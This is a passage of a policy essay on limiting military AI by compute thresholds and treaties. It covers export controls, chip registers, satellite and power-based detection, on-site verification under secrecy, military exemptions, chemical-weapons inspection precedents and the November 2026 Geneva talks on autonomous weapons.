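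Export controls can reduce the total supply of chips even when many people break them, as the shortages in Costello's records suggest. Critics of enforcement can point out that American chips kept reaching organisations on the Entity List, and that Reuters found more than $3 billion worth of Chinese computing projects that used restricted Nvidia chips. Stricter checks would probably do most to stop large shipments, since a hundred thousand chips are much harder to hide than sixteen. Controls are therefore better suited to limiting how many large models China can train than to keeping a PLA laboratory from getting a server. The decision to license H200s to Alibaba, whose models the PLA already uses, weakened the controls where they work best.

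## Limiting and checking military computing by treaty

Export controls let one country limit another's armed forces without limiting its own, whereas a treaty would bind the armed forces of every country that joined. No treaty limits military computing today, and the detailed proposals come from researchers and campaigners, not governments.

### A limit for armed forces alone

In June 2026 Fujimoto and Benz, two researchers at a US Department of Energy laboratory, proposed compute limits that would apply only to military AI. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, they accept that limits on general-purpose AI are contentious because they could slow innovation, expose private information and concentrate power. They think a limit on armed forces would avoid much of these problems.

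Fujimoto and Benz's proposal depends on the hypothesis that risk rises with compute more consistently in military AI than in AI generally. They want experiments on how compute affects autonomous weapons, tactical decisions and strategic planning. If these confirmed the hypothesis, states could build a shared system, similar to nuclear monitoring, to check how much computing each used to develop military AI. Fujimoto and Benz do not suggest a number of FLOP.

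They also offer no measurements to support the hypothesis. The closest evidence they cite comes from simulated crises in which language models played national leaders. All five models in a 2024 experiment escalated conflicts. Twelve newer models gave similar results in 2025, and better reasoning did not remove the danger. One of the original five was Llama 2 Chat, whose largest version took less than 10^24 FLOP to train. The problem therefore appeared in both small and large models, which is a reason to keep both away from nuclear weapons but not evidence that risk rises with compute.

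To test this hypothesis properly, researchers would need to score models of many sizes on both military and civilian tasks, then see whether risk tracked compute more closely for the military tasks. Nobody has published such a test.

### What a limit would catch

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements on AI, four of which set compute thresholds. The strictest, Scher and colleagues' *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and monitor those above 10^22. The two loosest would ban only runs above 10^27. These limits are general, but they show what a military one might look like.

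A drone's vision model is tiny by comparison. Suppose it has 10 million parameters and uses 30 billion FLOP to examine one picture. Training takes about three times as much computation per picture, so 100 passes through 100,000 pictures take 9×10^17 FLOP. One H100 could do that in 38 minutes at 40 per cent utilisation.

| Job | Training FLOP | Monitored above 10^22? | Banned above 10^24? | Banned above 10^27? |
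|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone vision model (assumed) | 9×10^17 | No | No | No |
| Fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter model on intercepted messages | 4.2×10^20 | No | No | No |
| Pretraining that model | 6.3×10^24 | Yes | Yes | No |
| GPT-6 Astra (estimate) | 9.4×10^26 | Yes | Yes | No, but only just |

The drone job, the one that guides a weapon, is the smallest in the table and takes about a billionth as much compute as the largest. It would escape monitoring even if the estimate were a thousand times too low. Gupta and Reddie (2026), in *The LLM Mirage*, report that Ukraine's armed forces already use models with millions of parameters on modest Nvidia computers. They also describe a Chinese dataset for training a model to find radars and missile components on American and allied destroyers. They conclude that the danger of a weapon depends on what it can do, who uses it and how, and that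 compute is a poor proxy for these.

The hypothesis therefore looks wrong for drones. It is more plausible for cyberattacks and strategic planning, where a general model's breadth helps and Gupta and Reddie's examples don't count against it. A limit on military compute could at best cover those two uses.

A military-only limit would still leave a gap, because a company could pretrain a large model for civilian customers and an army could then fine-tune it with 4.2×10^20 FLOP. Scher and colleagues propose a separate ban on further training above 10^23 FLOP, but this fine-tuning would use about 240 times less. The treaty could instead count the compute used to train the original model, but a military limit of 10^24 FLOP would then bar the army from using almost any leading commercial model. The US Department of Defense would be unlikely to accept that, having just put several of these models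 on its classified networks.

### Finding the chips

Whatever the limit, inspectors have to know where the chips are. A register would track each new AI chip from the factory to the building where its owner installs it. This is feasible because so few companies make the chips and their main parts. A register would work less well for chips that people already own. Of about 20.2 million AI chips in the world, Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million to an owner. Koopmanschap and Barten think researchers could trace many of the rest, but about a million might remain unaccounted for.

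A defence ministry would have to register the number, type and address of the chips it owned. Secrecy rules could probably allow it to disclose the number and type. The United States and Russia exchanged much more sensitive numbers, on missiles and warheads, under the New START treaty until Russia suspended its participation in 2023. The US supercomputing programme also publishes its GPU counts, except for its restricted systems. But the address of a secret site would give an enemy a target. A ministry might deposit a sealed list of addresses and open only the entries that inspectors picked.

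Satellites can photograph a country without its permission. Their images reveal data centres mainly through cooling equipment, which is distinctive at sites of about 10 megawatts or more (roughly 10,000 H100s, by Koopmanschap and Barten's estimate). One automatic classifier found every data centre above that size in its sample and missed all four below it. The cooling units for 1,000 chips look like a hospital's, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container.

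The table sets these sizes beside the time each cluster would need to reach a limit, again at 40 per cent utilisation.

| H100s | Visible from above, if nobody hides it? | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^25 FLOP | Time to 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | No | 9.6 months | 8 years | 800 years |
| 1,000 | Unlikely | 29 days | 9.6 months | 80 years |
| 10,000 | Mostly | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
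| 100,000 | Yes | 7 hours | 3 days | 9.6 months |

A ban on training runs above 10^24 FLOP is almost impossible to check from outside, because a container of chips could exceed that limit in under ten months. A limit of 10^27 FLOP is much easier to check, but it would not have stopped any known training run. A state could also divide a run among several small sites, using the low-communication methods described earlier. Koopmanschap and Barten think a state could even hide a cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

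Of the AI Arsenal's three sizes, satellites would easily find a national centre of 100 megawatts, might find a regional centre of 10 megawatts, and would probably miss a portable unit of one megawatt.

Electricity records could add to the satellite evidence, because a data centre draws a large and steady load, though aluminium smelters and cryptocurrency miners do too. The inspectors would need the power company's cooperation, and a base with its own power plant, as the US Army prefers, might leave no outside records. Detailed meter readings would also show when a military site was unusually busy, perhaps just before an attack. Monthly totals would reveal less, so a ministry could more easily agree to share them.

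### Checking what the chips do

Scher and colleagues propose that inspectors continuously check chip use at every declared cluster of about 16 H100s or more. The smaller new Air Force machine is that size. If the inspectors could not rule out banned training, the owner would have to switch the chips off. Scher and colleagues point out that US inspectors already work permanently in American slaughterhouses, but those inspectors work for the same government that makes the rules, and slaughterhouses don't hold military secrets.

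*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that inspectors install their own cameras, pointed at the chips, to show that nobody adds, removes or alters any. This is a small change at an ordinary data centre, but it would conflict with basic rules at a Secret or Top Secret site, where staff may not even bring their own phones into many rooms. A short visit to count servers, with the screens off and the labels covered, would be easier to arrange, and it would confirm the number of chips while revealing almost nothing about their use.

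Inspectors would need data from the machines to learn how they are used. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes three technical ways to get it: chips could log their own activity, devices on the cables could record the data that chips exchange, or sensors could measure power use. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording the traffic on the line that connects a whole data centre to the outside, so that the two sides don't have to trust the same chip.

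Each method would put a device approved by a rival inside a secret network or at its edge. An army would worry that the device was copying data, and a Chinese army would worry about any log kept by an American-designed chip. Power sensors are the least intrusive method. Air-gapped sites cannot report remotely, so someone would have to carry the records out on a disk after a security review. The review would protect secrets but also let the army change the records, unless the device had locked them first.

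The last method is to check a developer's records of its training runs. The developer declares each run, and inspectors repeat parts of it to see whether they get the same model. They also check that the declared jobs account for all the computing the site could have done:

U = n × p × u × t − D

The unexplained compute in FLOP is U = n × p × u × t − D, where n is the number of chips, p their peak speed in FLOP/s, u their utilisation, t the time in seconds and D the total FLOP of the declared jobs. In 30 days, 10,000 H100s at 40 per cent utilisation do about 1.03×10^25 FLOP. If the ministry declares only the 70-billion-parameter run, which took 6.3×10^24, about 4×10^24 remains unexplained, enough for about four runs at the strictest limit of 10^24 FLOP. The estimate has to be precise, because if utilisation could be anywhere from 36 to 44 per cent, the error is about 10^24 FLOP in either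 direction, as large as the limit.

A ministry might say that it used the missing computing to translate intercepted calls. To prove this, or to let inspectors repeat a training run, the ministry would have to show them the model and the data, which secrecy rules would forbid. Baker and colleagues suggest repeating the work in private on a small cluster that both sides guard, so that inspectors learn only whether the declaration was true. This is the most promising approach for military sites. However, Baker and colleagues say that many of the technologies are still unbuilt or untested, and that inspected states could probably get around the chip-based and external devices until research makes substantial progress.

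Inspectors could also use whistleblower programmes and staff interviews, which need no new technology. A soldier who told foreigners about a secret site would normally be committing a crime, so a treaty could require each member to protect such reports by law. Spying needs nobody's consent, and in practice governments would probably depend on it more than on any other method described here.

### What an exemption would do

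States negotiating a general limit on large training runs would probably ask to exempt their armed forces, because military secrecy makes inspection awkward. Koopmanschap and Barten start from the principle that an agreement must control any group of chips large enough to break it, but a military exemption would leave out some of the largest clusters. One AI Arsenal national centre, with 62,500 H100s, could do enough computing in 11 hours to exceed the threshold of the strictest proposed ban.

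The exemption would also make the rest of the treaty harder to enforce. A government could move a banned civilian project to a military base, or hire a company to do the work as a defence contractor. It could then copy the finished model to a civilian laboratory in minutes. Other members could not tell whether this had happened, so they would have a reason to use their own exemptions in the same way. A treaty meant to stop anyone from building a dangerously capable model would need to cover armed forces too.

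Fujimoto and Benz's proposal has a similar weakness, because it limits only military projects and a state can avoid the limits by calling a project civilian. Many sites already do both military and civilian work, including the US nuclear laboratories and the Chinese centre that houses Tianhe-2.

States would still have good reasons to want an exemption. Inspectors might discover a weakness that an enemy could exploit, and a treaty body with the power to switch off chips could interrupt air defence during a war. A government may also doubt its rivals' honesty and prefer to keep an option that it suspects they are keeping. Fujimoto and Benz acknowledge that inspections could expose weaknesses, but answer that some compromise is worth the reduction in risk.

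Nuclear inspection rules offer a possible compromise. Under the usual agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency, a state without nuclear weapons may withdraw nuclear material from inspection for a permitted military purpose, such as submarine fuel, but must keep the agency informed of the total amount. An AI treaty could similarly let armed forces keep their work secret but require them to declare how many chips they held. Other members would then know how much training the exempt sites could do at most, but not what they were training.

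### How chemical weapons inspectors enter military sites

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, shows that armed forces can accept foreign inspectors. States that owned chemical weapons had to declare them and destroy them under observation. Inspectors from the treaty's organisation in The Hague worked at US Army depots until the United States finished destroying its declared stockpile in July 2023.

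The convention also allows challenge inspections, in which any member can ask for an inspection of any site in another member's territory and the other country may not refuse. That country can protect its secrets through "managed access", which lets it remove documents, cover equipment, log off computers and limit chemical tests to showing whether banned substances are present. The inspected country may take up to 108 hours after the inspectors arrive in the country to let them into the site.

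Both of these protections would hinder inspectors of a computing treaty. A chemical plant may cover and switch off its computers, but those are what the inspectors of a computing treaty would need to examine. The delay would also matter more, because traces of a nerve agent can remain in soil and pipes for a long time, while a site could erase its disks well within 108 hours and its chips would keep no trace of the model they had trained. Inspectors could still count the chips, but for anything more they would need records that a tamper-proof device had been making since before the challenge.

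Another weakness of challenge inspections is that none has ever taken place. The threat of one may have deterred some violations, but it is hard to know. Routine visits to declared sites have a much better record, but they worked partly because the owners had agreed to give up the weapons altogether, which no army has agreed to do with AI.

Fujimoto and Benz describe a technical precedent from a treaty on nuclear missiles, which banned one of two Soviet missiles that looked the same from outside. Inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads, without opening them. Nobody has an equivalent measurement that distinguishes a dangerous AI model from a harmless one. Fujimoto and Benz concede that military AI will probably be harder to verify than biological weapons, whose treaty still has no inspection system after decades of negotiation.

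### The Geneva decision of November 2026

The main international talks on military AI concern weapons that choose and attack targets without human intervention. They take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 members decide by consensus. On 21 November 2026 the members assigned a group of government experts to draft an international instrument in 2027 and 2028. They postponed deciding whether it would be legally binding, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

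The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that favoured binding rules or were open to negotiating them. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia maintained that existing law was enough. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the text was weakened overnight. By 3.30 in the morning, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and a reference to "prohibitions and restrictions" had been removed. The ICRC (2026), the Red Cross body that promotes the laws of war, regretted the lack of a clear mandate for binding rules. Switzerland, which chaired the conference, called the result a significant step forward.

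Neither account of the decision mentions a limit on computing power. The experts' earlier draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), has no rule on chips, data centres or training runs either. It would ban autonomous weapons that cannot comply with the laws of war, and it would require human judgement and control suited to the situation. It also says states should limit the targets, area and duration of an attack and be able to deactivate the weapon in time. The experts revised the draft before adopting it in September 2026. Their chairman's summary, in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, lists a definition, human control, risk reduction and accountability, but nothing on computing power.

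This approach suits small weapons better than a compute limit does. Under the 2025 draft, a state should review any change that significantly affects how a weapon selects its targets. That would cover a drone model retrained in 38 minutes on one chip. But the draft's definition leaves out software that only recommends targets to a person, so it would exclude most of what Maven does.

Other researchers would limit particular uses directly. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) calls for a ban on AI systems that decide on nuclear launches and on "AI generals" that direct human soldiers. These bans would cover dangerous uses whatever the size of the model. But they would be even harder to check than a compute limit, because a command system looks the same from outside whether a person or a program makes the decision.

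Under the Geneva mandate, a government could propose a compute limit in 2027, but any member could block it. The United States opposed even a binding treaty on autonomous weapons and is planning the AI Arsenal. Løvold expects states that want binding rules to pursue them in another forum. No single state could veto a treaty there, but if the United States, China and Russia stayed out, it would not apply to the armed forces whose computing most worries the other states.
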